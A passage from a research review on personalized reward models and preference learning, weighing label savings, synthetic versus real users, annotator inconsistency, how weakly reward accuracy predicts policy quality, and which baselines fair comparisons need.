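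Asking people about pairs on which copies of the reward model disagree can make this worse, because those pairs often look identical to a person. With scripted labels, selecting pairs by disagreement clearly helped on a drawer-opening task but made no difference on some other tasks. On those other tasks, a developer could ask people about random pairs, which are easier to judge, and lose little.

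Hejna and Sadigh used even fewer labels when people answered the questions than when a program did. They collected 64 human labels for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, compared with 200 for each task from the program. The main user, an expert, took about 9 to 11 seconds per question, including time spent waiting for the policies to train. The other three users had experience with robot learning. The researchers ran each method twice per task with human labels, instead of five times. They never gave PEBBLE 20 times as many human labels, which would have meant 1,280 for the window task. The trials are evidence that transfer can beat PEBBLE with the same small number of human labels, but they do not measure how many human labels transfer saves.

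PrefO2O's source labels came from people, but its comparison on the target tasks relied mostly on labels generated by programs. Wang and colleagues say it matches or exceeds methods trained on real human feedback, though only one baseline had human labels on the target tasks, a retest of Hejna and Sadigh's method with few source labels. The baseline they treat as an upper bound learned from labels that a program computed from the true reward.

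### Synthetic users and real ones

Researchers can give synthetic users any tastes and as many labels as they need. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant with a memory should apply a user's stored preferences, uses invented profiles. This lets researchers fix what the assistant remembers, vary the situation and define a correct answer, without the privacy problems of real profiles. Such a benchmark can diagnose a specific failure, but it can't show how much real users would gain.

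Variational preference learning beat a shared model by about 25 points on two synthetic users whose preferences always followed a fixed rule, but it had no advantage on the real users in PRISM. Real users also supply little data. PRISM has about six conversations per person, and Cai and colleagues kept half of them for testing. Reddit TLDR has far more labels per person, but they come from 40 paid labellers rather than users of an assistant.

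Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine real and synthetic data in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with up to ten of that user's earlier posts and a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, they had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on average on the personal criteria, and the second kind about 1.5.

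The best reward model chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and qualities that everyone likes. Annotators also rated the rejected responses lower on helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0), although Ma and colleagues say the responses differ only in how well they suit the user. The best-scoring model was Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot test whether a method learns from a user's previous choices.

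*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests how well language models predict real people's judgements when given one to eight of each person's earlier judgements as examples. The models correctly predicted 49% of a person's labels on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. Always predicting the person's most frequent label did slightly better on harmlessness, at 50%. The majority verdict of three annotators matched individual labels 77% to 80% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the person's own vote counts towards the majority. With eight examples, the models were about 4 percentage points more accurate when the examples came from the same person than when they came from somebody else.

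Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because people do not always agree with themselves. Suppose that a person answers the same comparisons twice, independently, and gives the same answer on a proportion a of them. No model can then predict more than

[1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

of the person's answers on average. With 80% self-agreement the limit is 89%, and with 60% it is 72%. An accuracy of 65% would be disappointing in the first case and fairly close to the limit in the second. Developers therefore need repeated comparisons from the same users to tell how much room for improvement remains.

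Removing a few careless annotators is unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme, relative to random answering. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot behaviour, asks people to repeat annotations and gives more weight to participants whose answers are stable. This makes the average less noisy but gives less weight to undecided people, even though a robot would still have to serve them.

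### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

The robot studies measured the success of the trained policies, so their estimates don't depend on how well reward accuracy predicts that success. Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy on held-out comparisons, so their half-point gain benefits users only if a more accurate reward model produces a better assistant.

Reward model accuracy is only weakly linked to policy performance in the studies that measured both. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on its benchmark. Policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. All eight reward models were strong,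 so these results do not show that a bad one would do equally well.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tested reward-guided decoding on personal preferences. In this method, a reward model steers a language model's choice of words without changing its weights. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for reward accuracy and policy accuracy. If there are no ties, this means the more accurate of two reward models gave the more accurate policy in only 54% to 66% of pairs. Reward models 20 points apart in accuracy produced nearly identical policies, so a half-point gain is very little evidence of a better assistant.

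Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts policy quality better than earlier ones do. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the resulting responses. The rank correlation was 0.26 when they used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when they used it to train a policy with PPO. For a benchmark based on PRISM, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14. They defend the rankings by noting that they measured each accuracy on about a thousand comparisons, but each correlation is calculated from only six models, which in random order would show a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The policy tests also used the same questions and personal criteria as their benchmark, which favours it over the other benchmarks.

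Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that an accurate reward model can give responses such similar scores that a policy learns slowly. Similar scores cannot explain the weak correlation for picking the best of 16 responses, because that method depends only on the order of the scores. A mismatch between the benchmark's responses and the policy's own could affect both methods. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable because it usually makes a reward model harder to exploit.

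Evaluations of personalised policies also tend to replace the user with a language model. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained policies on a personalised reward model and had three language models rate how well the responses suited each user. In a more direct test, the users who supplied the labels would compare the personalised assistant's answers with those of an assistant trained on a shared reward model.

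### The baselines a fair test needs

A method that claims to save labels needs at least three comparisons, all with the same target labels available:

- A reward model trained from scratch on the target labels shows whether the source data help at all.
- One shared model, trained on the pooled source labels and used unchanged, shows whether adapting to the target is worth the labels it requires.
- A model pretrained on the same source labels and then fine-tuned on the target labels shows whether the special method is better than ordinary transfer.

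Each comparison should cover several label budgets. The saving is then the difference in how many labels two methods need to reach the same result, and nobody has to guess a budget in advance.

| Study | From scratch | Shared model, unchanged | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | Yes | No | Partly: Init, which starts from meta-learned weights |
| Wang and colleagues (PrefO2O) | Yes, with program labels | No | No |
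| Cai and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly: only each user's weights |
| Poddar and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Only a meta-learned reward | Yes |

In their multilingual experiments, Lin and colleagues compared MAML with both training on target labels alone and joint training followed by the same adaptation. For assistants, another useful comparison is a model with the user's past choices in its prompt. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, a 7-billion-parameter model with retrieved examples in its prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

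The most useful baseline missing from the PrefO2O experiments is the pretrained reward model used unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested their system without that model but not without the copied labels. If the pretrained model alone had done as well as the full system, a developer could have skipped the matching step.
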